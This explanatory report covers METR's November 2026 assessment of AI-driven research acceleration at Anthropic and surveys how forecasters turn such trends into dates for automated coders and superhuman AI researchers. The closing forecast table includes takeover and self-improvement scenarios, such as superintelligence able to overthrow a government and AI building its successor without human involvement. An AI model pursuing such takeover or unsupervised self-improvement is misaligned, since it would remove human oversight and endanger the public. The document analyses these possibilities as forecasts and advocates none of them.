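METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is based on eleven weeks of work at Anthropic ending on 29 October. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test results, training computation, staff numbers and AI use.

METR took no payment for the work, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

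The main published evidence comes from the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which also covers unreleased models. METR compared the AECI's growth before and after October 2025.

| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| AECI, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
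| With all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The last row is a judgement based on all the evidence, including what Anthropic redacted, and applies only to well-specified tasks. METR's team disagreed about it, though most people on the project now think a doubling is likely.

Any doubling time calculated from this is speculative. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, dprkay (2026) gives the recent trend on METR's chart as 29 points a year. Dividing by 1.9 puts the earlier rate at about 15 points, close to the pace of Epoch AI's public index since 2024. If five points still correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, Anthropic's doubling time would have fallen from about four months to about two. Nobody has shown that a point means the same on both indices or that the conversion still works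 for much stronger models, and the estimate depends on both.

Epoch AI's public index showed no such change up to September, possibly because some of Anthropic's strongest models were still unreleased. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of them, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times in its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

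METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI, but calls the estimate substantially uncertain. It thinks other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. METR says Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety.

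Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration are also missing. She works at METR but took no part in the project and hasn't seen the unredacted report. For everyone outside the two organisations, the 80% is an informed opinion they can't check.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean readers have to take the report's most important claim on trust.

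### Other explanations for the speed-up

Naam thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the leading companies, and the lower figure of 1.4 with all developers included fits that view. METR suggests that Anthropic's models may have been less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models, in which case a comparison with rivals would understate Anthropic's progress. Gains from catching up should fade once a company reaches the front, so another year of data would help test Naam's explanation.

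Another version of the catch-up argument does not imply such a slowdown. In a comment on the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), written after METR's report, the forum writer nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's pace on the public index roughly doubled once, in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's roughly doubled once, in late 2025. Anthropic may have sped up because it adopted the same large-scale reinforcement learning as OpenAI, but later.

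OpenAI's speed-up also lasted, and nobody credited it to coding agents. So the fact that Anthropic's speed-up has lasted doesn't by itself suggest that AI is the cause. METR accepts that other causes mattered at the start, but its reasons for thinking AI has since become the main cause are mostly in the redacted material. That makes this objection probably the hardest to answer from public evidence.

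Part of the rise in the chart might also be a one-off jump. Like Todd, Ord attributes this part to the larger training run behind Claude Mythos. After allowing for it, he estimates an acceleration of about 1.4 times, according to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. On the scale above, this would mean roughly 21 points of steady progress in a year and a jump of about eight.

dprkay finds that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits well, though a jump alone does not. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the acceleration. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, adds that the test scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part it was free to publish.

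Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow, which would make normal progress look fast. If the normal rate were 25% higher than the one METR used, the acceleration would fall from 1.9 times to about 1.5 times. METR lists this among the reasons its estimate could be too high. It also repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, benchmarks and sets of models, and most versions still showed progress at about twice the earlier rate. Those checks make it less likely that the result is due to chance, but they don't establish what pace would have been normal for Anthropic.

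The index may also exaggerate the gain because it focuses on tasks whose answers are easy to check. METR limits its conclusion to such tasks for this reason, and OpenAI's data on its own staff's requests show that gains on ordinary work can lag far behind. But METR thinks the AECI has sometimes understated the growth in real-world impact. For example, growth in maths scores has not sped up much, even though AI has begun to solve famous open problems.

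### Computing power for experiments

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Naam, who summarises their analysis, adds that it does not establish how much of the gain came from AI.

METR replied that training computation had not grown faster than before, but AI companies also use computing power to test ideas before they commit to a large training run. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) examines this second use. Tadepalli had earlier tried to check METR's result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but came away convinced, and he objects instead to the 80% figure.

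Tadepalli uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

If AI doubles what researchers can do, their company has a strong incentive to double their computing power too, because otherwise they can't test the extra ideas. Progress then doubles, with 55% of the increase attributed to labour and 45% to computing power. Tadepalli uses the same proportions to divide METR's 80% into 44% for AI and 36% for computing power.

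The table shows how much AI alone would speed up progress under different assumptions. Since speed-ups multiply, each value is the total acceleration raised to the power of AI's share.

| Total acceleration | If AI's share is 80% | If AI's share is 44% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
| 1.9 times | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 3 times | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |

AI makes a difference in every case, but in most of them it does not double the pace of progress on its own.

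The 44% figure assumes that Anthropic could buy more computing power at a steady price. If the price rises as Anthropic uses more, Anthropic would have added less computing power, and AI would deserve more of the credit. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share reaches 80% only if the cost of additional computing power rises about 2.5-fold with each doubling, according to the summary in Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026). That increase seems steep, even with chip prices rising.

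AI could also get part of the credit for the extra computing power, since Anthropic may have bought it because AI made it more useful. This fits METR's interviews, in which one researcher spoke of being able to "spam 10 ideas at Claude". Testing each idea takes computing power.

### Why 12-fold uplift is not 12-fold progress

Uplift is how many times faster people do their own work with AI than without it. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic staff estimated their uplift at about 12 times with the best internal model, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR estimated that acceleration, which is how much faster the models improve overall, was only about twofold.

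The two numbers can both be right because some work doesn't speed up. If AI makes a share s of the work k times faster, the total gain is

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If half the work gets 12 times faster and the other half doesn't change, the work as a whole gets done 1.85 times faster. Even if the first half took no time, the whole would be only twice as fast. If 90% of the work got 12 times faster, the whole would be only 5.7 times faster.

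Training computation is another limit. Cotra works out the uplift needed to double the pace of overall progress. Because capability also depends on training computation, which has not accelerated, algorithms must improve at more than twice their old rate. In the earlier example, effective compute grew 15-fold a year, from fivefold growth in computation and threefold growth in efficiency. Doubling that pace means 225-fold growth a year. With computation still growing fivefold, efficiency would have to grow 45-fold a year, which is 3.5 times its old rate measured in doublings. Cotra's own estimate is lower, at two to three times the old rate.

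Better algorithms need experiments as well as people. If the two matter equally and computing power for experiments follows its earlier trend, the speed of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of uplift. Doubling or tripling that speed would take an uplift of four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times, because faster research has already used up some of the easier ideas.

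Cotra notes that this is close to the 12 times that staff report. The match isn't strong evidence, because her estimate assumes that computing power for experiments followed its earlier trend. If it rose along with uplift, as in Tadepalli's model, an uplift of two or three would be enough to explain the same acceleration.

The self-reports are also unreliable. They come from informal polls on Slack, a workplace chat service, and METR considers them very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the way it framed its questions. METR's 2025 trial showed that developers can believe AI is speeding them up when it is slowing them down.

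Staff may not have meant the same thing by "12 times" either. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict definition for the fourfold gain that Anthropic reported earlier. AI would have to be as useful as letting every technical employee work four hours for each hour that passes, whether they are coding, thinking or in meetings. Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful. Under this definition, someone who writes code 12 times faster but spends most of the day deciding what to test would fall well short of a 12-fold gain.

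Output figures can also overstate productivity gains. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. The company's *When AI builds itself* calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

### Anthropic's own account of its pace

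Anthropic's published estimates of how much AI speeds up research rose quickly during the second half of 2026. In its August Risk Report, the company said that AI had made research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests were saturating.

METR later concluded that the public version of that report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's analysis of Anthropic's private data from August put the figure at 1.97 times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning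 threshold.

In September, Anthropic still did not claim a sustained doubling in speed. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to the newsletter thezvi.

Anthropic also introduced its R&D Automation Index that month. The index estimates the share of the company's AI research that Claude leads, meaning it does the work from start to finish under human supervision. That share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the index's ratings, so the models' errors could affect the trend.

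This share is a poor measure of how much AI sped up research. If Claude had done that 26% instantly and the rest had taken as long as before, research would have been only 1.35 times as fast. Most of the speed-up therefore probably came from AI helping people with work they still led. This fits METR's interviews, in which researchers said that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though they saw early signs that it soon might.

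In early November, Anthropic said in a stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, which includes a doubling of pace. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic said in a later filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its current pace and on what it expects from its next models. McCandlish had promised a separate report with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace within weeks of METR's report.

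### Whether the loop can keep going

METR found no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, data, or computing power for training or experiments that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But it isn't confident in this finding, and its view changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic also redacted most of the details, so outsiders can't compare METR's view with the limits on chips, power and money described in the previous section.

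Cotra argues, without relying on the redacted evidence, that a fixed uplift gives slower and slower progress as ideas get harder to find. Anthropic would therefore need a rising uplift to maintain twice its old pace without faster growth in computing power. If AI really has kept it at that pace for months, each new model must be adding enough uplift to make up for the harder problems. The loop would then be at least close to sustaining itself.

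That conclusion is weaker if extra computing power supplied much of the boost. In the first example, a fourfold gain in research labour made research only twice as fast, because computing power for experiments stayed fixed. A next doubling of ability that needed three times as much research therefore took one and a half times as long as the last. If the company also quadruples its computing power, research goes four times as fast and the same doubling takes only three quarters as long as the last. A loop can therefore appear to sustain itself while a company is buying chips quickly, then fade when it can't buy enough.

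Anthropic probably can't keep expanding its computing power at the present rate for long, because chips and money are limited. Google has not reported a similar speed-up. Over the next year, it would be especially informative to see whether Anthropic's pace holds up if its computing power grows more slowly.

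## How forecasters turn a trend into a date

Forecasters turn a doubling time into a date by adding a starting point and a target. The arithmetic is simple, and they disagree mostly about the numbers that go into it and whether the trend will stay exponential. During 2026, one of the best-known forecasting groups moved its dates forward by years, partly because of new data and partly because it changed its method.

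### Counting the doublings

If AI can now complete tasks of length h, the milestone requires length H, and the horizon doubles every T months, then

wait in months = T × log₂(H/h)

METR put the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in March 2026. From 16 hours, it takes 3.4 doublings to reach a working month of 167 hours and about seven to reach a working year of 2,000 hours, which is 125 times as long as 16 hours.

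| Doubling time | Date for a working month | Date for a working year |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | Late 2027 |
| 4 months | Spring 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| 196 days | January 2028 | End of 2029 |

Setting the threshold at a working year instead of a working month moves the forecast date back by about ten months at the fastest rate and almost two years at the slowest. Requiring 80% success moves it back further. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about four hours, so a working year is nine doublings away. At four months per doubling, the 80% horizon would reach a working year in March 2029.

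The starting point also depends on the kind of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI's 50% horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks whose results are easy to check than on METR's suite. If that ratio holds for Mythos Preview, AI could complete working-year-long tasks of this kind by early 2027. Naam would start from real requests at AI companies, where the horizon is much shorter. OpenAI's October figures imply a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours on its own research tasks, which moves the date for working-year-long tasks to early 2030. Both dates assume that the horizon doubles every four months.

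In December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wondered whether an automated coder would need an 80% horizon of one month or 100 years. Going from one month to 100 years would take ten doublings, or more than three years at the recent pace.

In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Ajeya Cotra questions whether very long tasks are really single tasks. Several people can divide up a month-long project, though they can't usefully share the job of fixing one failing test. Most software projects that take many months may be collections of tasks that take a few weeks each. If so, AI agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks might be able to work on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. Cotra doubts this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might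 itself be a two-month task. But her argument suggests a working year could be too high a threshold.

### Whether each doubling comes sooner than the last

Some forecasters expect time horizons to grow faster than exponentially, even without AI speeding up research. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which introduced the AI Futures Project's current model, explains that an AI that outperformed people on tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. If such an AI will ever exist, the time horizon has to reach infinity at some date, which is impossible with exponential growth.

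Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Seven doublings then take 21 months instead of 28, and the horizon reaches a working year in December 2027 instead of mid-2028. All the remaining doublings fit into another 19 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in July 2029. If each doubling takes only 5% less time, the horizon reaches a working year in March 2028, three months later, but doesn't become infinite until November 2032. Forecasters can hardly distinguish 5% from 10% with a few noisy measurements, yet the difference moves the date of an infinite horizon by more than three years.

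This choice greatly affects the AI Futures Project's results. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa notes that changing this one parameter could move the date of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. He considers the time horizon too poorly defined to settle the parameter's value. In December 2025, Kokotajlo found that switching his version of the model to a plain exponential moved the date from 2029 to 2034, or to 2030 if he also used the recent four-month doubling time.

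In December, Kokotajlo leaned against reading the faster growth since 2024 as the start of the upward bend. Other benchmarks had sped up too, including ones that nobody expects to grow faster than exponentially, and the growth of reinforcement learning was another possible explanation. The argument from an infinite horizon is sound, but it doesn't establish when the bend begins. The bend could begin well after AI has automated coding, in which case an exponential would give the better date for that milestone.

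### What goes into the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model simulates an AI company instead of extending a straight line through time. It projects the company's computing power and research staff, and uses them to calculate how fast effective compute grows. The predicted date for an automated coder depends on how much effective compute it would take. In the original version, forecasters estimated that amount by choosing a required time horizon and estimating how the horizon rises with effective compute. If growth in chips or staff slows, the predicted date moves later.

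The simulation also includes a feedback loop in which effective compute grows faster as AI takes over more of the coding, until computing power for experiments becomes the limit.

After the automated coder, most further gains come from research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. A company with poor taste wastes its computing power on experiments that teach it little. The model assumes that AI's taste improves with effective compute. A superhuman AI researcher arrives when AI's taste matches the best human researcher's. How long this takes depends on how good AI's taste already is when coding becomes fully automated.

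In the last stage, the question is whether the loop sustains itself, as in the earlier formula for successive doublings. With Lifland's December 2025 parameters, each doubling of research uplift in the typical simulation took 20% longer than the last if only taste improved, so progress would also depend on more computing power. In 38% of simulations, the doublings got shorter.

The program runs many simulations with different values for its 33 parameters and reports the spread of dates. Only some of the values come from data, and the rest are intuitive guesses. The forecasters then adjust the results by judgement, so the dates in headlines mix calculation and opinion. In December, Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, moved his median for an automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and possible shortages of data.

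### Uplift and revenue as alternatives to task length

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, introduced two other ways to place the automated-coder threshold. They prefer coding uplift, which is uplift among software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they extrapolate uplift minus one. If u is the present uplift and U is the uplift at the milestone,

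wait in months = T × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The gain, which is the uplift minus 1, has to rise from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028.

The choice of threshold matters much less with this method. The full model puts an automated coder's uplift at 32 instead of 20, but using 32 in the simple formula makes the date less than four months later. The present uplift matters more. METR's February study gave estimates of about 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought both were probably too low. Starting from 1.2 moves the date to spring 2029, and starting from 1.04 moves it to spring 2030.

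The doubling time is uncertain as well. The figure from Anthropic's staff surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain above 1 grew 12-fold, from 0.25 to 3, and doubled about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend, and Kokotajlo chose five months partly out of deference to colleagues. The two surveys are not directly comparable, since the first figure is the median for 30 heavy users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the second is a geometric mean. METR was already sceptical of such self-reports, so even the five-month estimate is fairly uncertain.

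The other new method uses revenue. The AI Futures Project found that the leading AI company's annual revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The project extended this relationship and guessed how much revenue a company would have when it first built an automated coder. Revenue shows that customers find AI useful, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers. The forecasters expected revenue growth to slow, so they used five- to sevenfold a year instead of the recent tenfold.

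Forecasts based on task length, uplift and revenue gave similar dates, which the forecasters found surprising and somewhat encouraging. But the same people chose the uncertain values for each method. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but acknowledged that they might have favoured values that confirmed their existing views, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift formula before choosing his. The agreement is some evidence for the dates, but much weaker evidence than agreement between three independent groups would be.

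### How the dates moved during 2026

The table shows the median dates for an automated coder. A forecaster thinks the milestone is equally likely to come before or after their median date.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Shorter doubling time |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Uplift and revenue added |

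In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) adopted METR's new task suite and added recent models. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland lowered his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he reduced the 80% horizon he required of an automated coder from three years to one. In the simple calculation, that change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months, so a good part of his revision came from lowering the requirement.

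The forecasters called the August changes slight, and the ranges around the medians remained wide. Kokotajlo gave an 80% chance that an automated coder would arrive between January 2027 and April 2030. Lifland's 80% range was June 2027 to October 2070.

A much bigger revision followed on 10 November, five days after METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone than an automated coder, would probably arrive in 2027. Lifland's previous median for the superhuman researcher was about 2030, according to thezvi's *Quickly, There’s No Time*. The group also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

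The group calculated from METR's figures that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of an acceleration that large by November at less than 4%.

A rough calculation shows why it was so unlikely in the model. Suppose AI doubles the speed of coding, as Kokotajlo estimated in August, and coding is half of research work. Research work as a whole then goes 1.33 times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally, algorithms improve only 1.15 times as fast. Growth in training computation, which supplies about 60% of progress in the earlier example of 15-fold growth a year, doesn't speed up, so overall progress is only about 1.06 times as fast.

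The model's design contributed too. The forecasters had rebuilt it in December 2025 because their earlier version exaggerated the effect of partly automated research. The new version accounted for ideas getting harder to find and for limited computing power, so large accelerations tended to appear only once AI had automated most coding. After the November result, Lifland and colleagues looked for mistakes in the parameters and the structure but reached no strong conclusion about what had gone wrong.

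The updated forecast is based only on what happened after November in the simulations where AI's contribution to the pace that month matched METR's estimate. The table compares the result with simpler extrapolations from the same update.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Staff-reported uplift, extended exponentially | Mid-2028 |
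| Share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extra uplift from each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, filtered on 1.7 times in November | February 2027 |
| The same, also filtered on 1.2 times in May | Later than February 2027 |

The filtered model gives an earlier date than the straight line because the remaining simulations usually start with better research taste and AI keeps speeding up the research. Adding the May estimate removes many of the simulations with the steepest growth, which makes the date later.

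Filtering is a normal way to learn from new evidence, but it works badly if the model itself is wrong. It then selects unusual parameter values that happen to make up for the error, and those values may predict poorly afterwards. A model that gave the present such a low probability probably deserves less trust about next year, and the simple extrapolations seem a better guide here. Most of these extrapolations depend on data from Anthropic, though, so they could all be wrong for the same reason.

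The result also depends on METR's judgement that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. With Tadepalli's lower share of 44%, AI alone would have made progress about 1.3 times as fast, rather than 1.7 times. The evidence would still favour earlier dates, but much less strongly. thezvi agreed with the direction of the revision but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also worried that some people were treating the fastest outcome as the expected one.

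All the November dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. The August forecasts similarly assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Before August, the forecasters were inconsistent about whether they allowed for government intervention, so the older dates are not strictly comparable.

The condition matters to anyone using the dates for planning. Suppose the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is 60% if nobody slows down, and there is a one-in-three chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it that year. The overall chance is then 40%. If the first one is built in 2028 or later, the forecast may have been wrong, or people may have slowed down because of it.

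### A simpler model that gives 2032

Kwa's February 2026 model uses eight parameters instead of 33 and leaves out time horizons altogether. He assumes that AI can do a share f of research tasks so quickly that they no longer hold anyone up, and that people do the rest. With L human researchers, the effective amount of labour is L/(1 − f). Automating half the tasks doubles it, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. Software efficiency S then improves at the rate

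S′ = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

C is computing power, and α and ζ set how much labour and computing power contribute. A higher β means improvements get harder to find as the software gets better. The share f follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, approaching 100% without reaching it.

The forecast date depends heavily on how quickly f rises. Under Kwa's range of values, effective compute has to grow between 4.5-fold and 67-fold for f to go from 50% to 73%. He starts with software efficiency growing fivefold a year and computing power growing 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. If that rate continued, f would take between 2.7 and 7.5 years to go from 50% to 99%. Starting from 50% in January 2026, it would reach 99% between late 2028 and mid-2033. Kwa's simulations add the feedback from automation and slower growth in computing power after 2029, and they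 start with f between 25% and 50%. Their median date for 99% automation is 2032.

Kwa made several assumptions that lead to later dates for superhuman AI researchers: the task-length trend never makes growth faster than exponential, AI never automates the last few tasks, and superhuman research taste gives no extra boost. He still found it hard to get a date after 2036 without assuming both that improvements get much harder to find and that automation responds slowly to better models. He concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it.

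That conclusion is stronger than his evidence supports. Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model, describes its parameters as educated guesses and says he doesn't put much weight on the exact dates. Testing it on earlier years probably wouldn't help, since AI automated very little research before 2025. He also wrote nine months before METR reported on Anthropic, so his 2032 date doesn't account for that evidence. Kwa's model is still useful because it shows that rapid automation doesn't require the most disputed assumptions in the AI Futures Model.

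### How earlier forecasts have done

The AI Futures Project published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, coding agents in the scenario start to speed up AI research substantially in 2027, and superintelligence follows by early 2028. Some of the team expected slower progress, including Lifland, whose median forecast for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger version of the automated coder, was 2030.

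In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario with actual events and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July and gave a range of 70 to 90% in August.

A grade like this can also be used to calculate a date. The scenario has AI automating coding at the start of 2027, about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that would take 32 months, until the end of 2027. At 75%, it would take 28 months, until August 2027. In February, the forecasters also allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the dates to mid-2028.

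A single percentage hides large differences between the predictions:

| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI revenue of $18 billion a year by the end of 2025 | About $20 billion |
| A company worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached this in October |
| 80% time horizon | 1.04 times the pace of the intended curve, 0.66 times that of the published one |

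The last row has two results because the team's original graph contained an error. Taking each prediction separately would also have given an average of 75% in February instead of 65%.

Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while AI's uplift to research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. One of the scenario's authors replied that revenue had since overtaken the prediction. The shortfall in uplift is more serious, because the scenario depends on AI speeding up research. By November, the group calculated that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. Either uplift rose extraordinarily fast in 2026 or the earlier estimates were poor, and both are probably true.

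The underlying model drew criticism from the start. In 2025, titotal wrote in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that most of the objections still stood after an early revision. The AI Futures Project said in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* that some of the points had been useful in building the new version. That version predicted a superhuman coder three to five years later than the old one, more because of improvements to the model than because of new evidence. In December 2025, Kokotajlo also thought a slowdown was more likely than not within a year or two. The revision fixed real mistakes, but the 2026 data soon moved the dates earlier again.

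Other forecasters also underestimated AI progress in 2026. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI research to speed up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Cotra's forecast is a clearer test because she published numbers in advance. On 14 January, she predicted that the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks would be 24 hours at the end of 2026. She gave it a 20% chance of being below about 15 hours and a 20% chance of being above about 40.

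Opus 4.6 came out in February with a horizon of about 12 hours, so one more doubling by the end of the year would have reached Cotra's median. Within weeks, she wrote that her forecast already felt "much too conservative". She didn't trust the exact 12-hour figure, but Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once, and four of them reliably. Her new guess for the end of the year was more than 100 hours. Reaching 100 hours from 12 would take about three doublings in ten months, which is close to the recent pace.

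METR's suite can't show whether her second forecast was right, because even Mythos Preview's interval, from 8.5 to 55 hours, includes her original median of 24 hours.

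## Why experts' dates differ by decades

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Six months earlier, the median expert on a large panel had put AGI at 2050. Different definitions explain very little of this gap, even though the two groups were forecasting different milestones under different conditions. Definitions do explain many other disagreements about dates.

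### The forecasts side by side

The 2050 date comes from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey the Forecasting Research Institute ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The institute surveyed AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour. The institute also put the same question to superforecasters, who have an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments. Their median was 2047.

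The research group AI Impacts surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences. It released its latest results in September 2026, but the researchers answered the survey in December 2024. They gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers and analysed answers from 1,580.

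Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter and revise forecasts, has two long-running questions about AI. One is about "weakly general AI", meaning a single system that passes several tests, including a conversation test and an old video game. The other is about the "first general AI system", which must pass harder tests, such as assembling a model car from written instructions. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compared five groups of forecasters, including Metaculus users, and found that every group had moved its dates earlier in recent years.

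Several people have given new forecasts since METR reported on Anthropic on 5 November. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but speaks for himself. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) reports his estimate for superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host, gives his own forecast in The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap*. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) compares the forecasts of two AI researchers, Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil.

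Two other individual forecasts predate METR's report. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave his in May, as The Decoder reported. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, sets out his views in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2042 | No major disruption to science |
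| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Every occupation can be fully automated | 50% by 2098 | No major disruption to science |
| Andrej Karpathy | October 2025 | AGI | About a decade away | None stated |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AGI as defined above | 2050 | Most panellists agree before 2100 that AGI exists |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI as defined above | 2047 | Most panellists agree before 2100 that AGI exists |
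| Clark | May 2026 | AI builds its successor with no human involvement | About 30% by 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 | None stated |
| Alexander | June 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 | None stated |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 | None stated |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 | None stated |
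| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year | No slowdown |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030 | None stated |
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert, through rapid self-improvement | Over 50% before 2029 | None stated |
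| Erdil | November 2026 | The same event as Kokotajlo | About 20% before 2029 | None stated |
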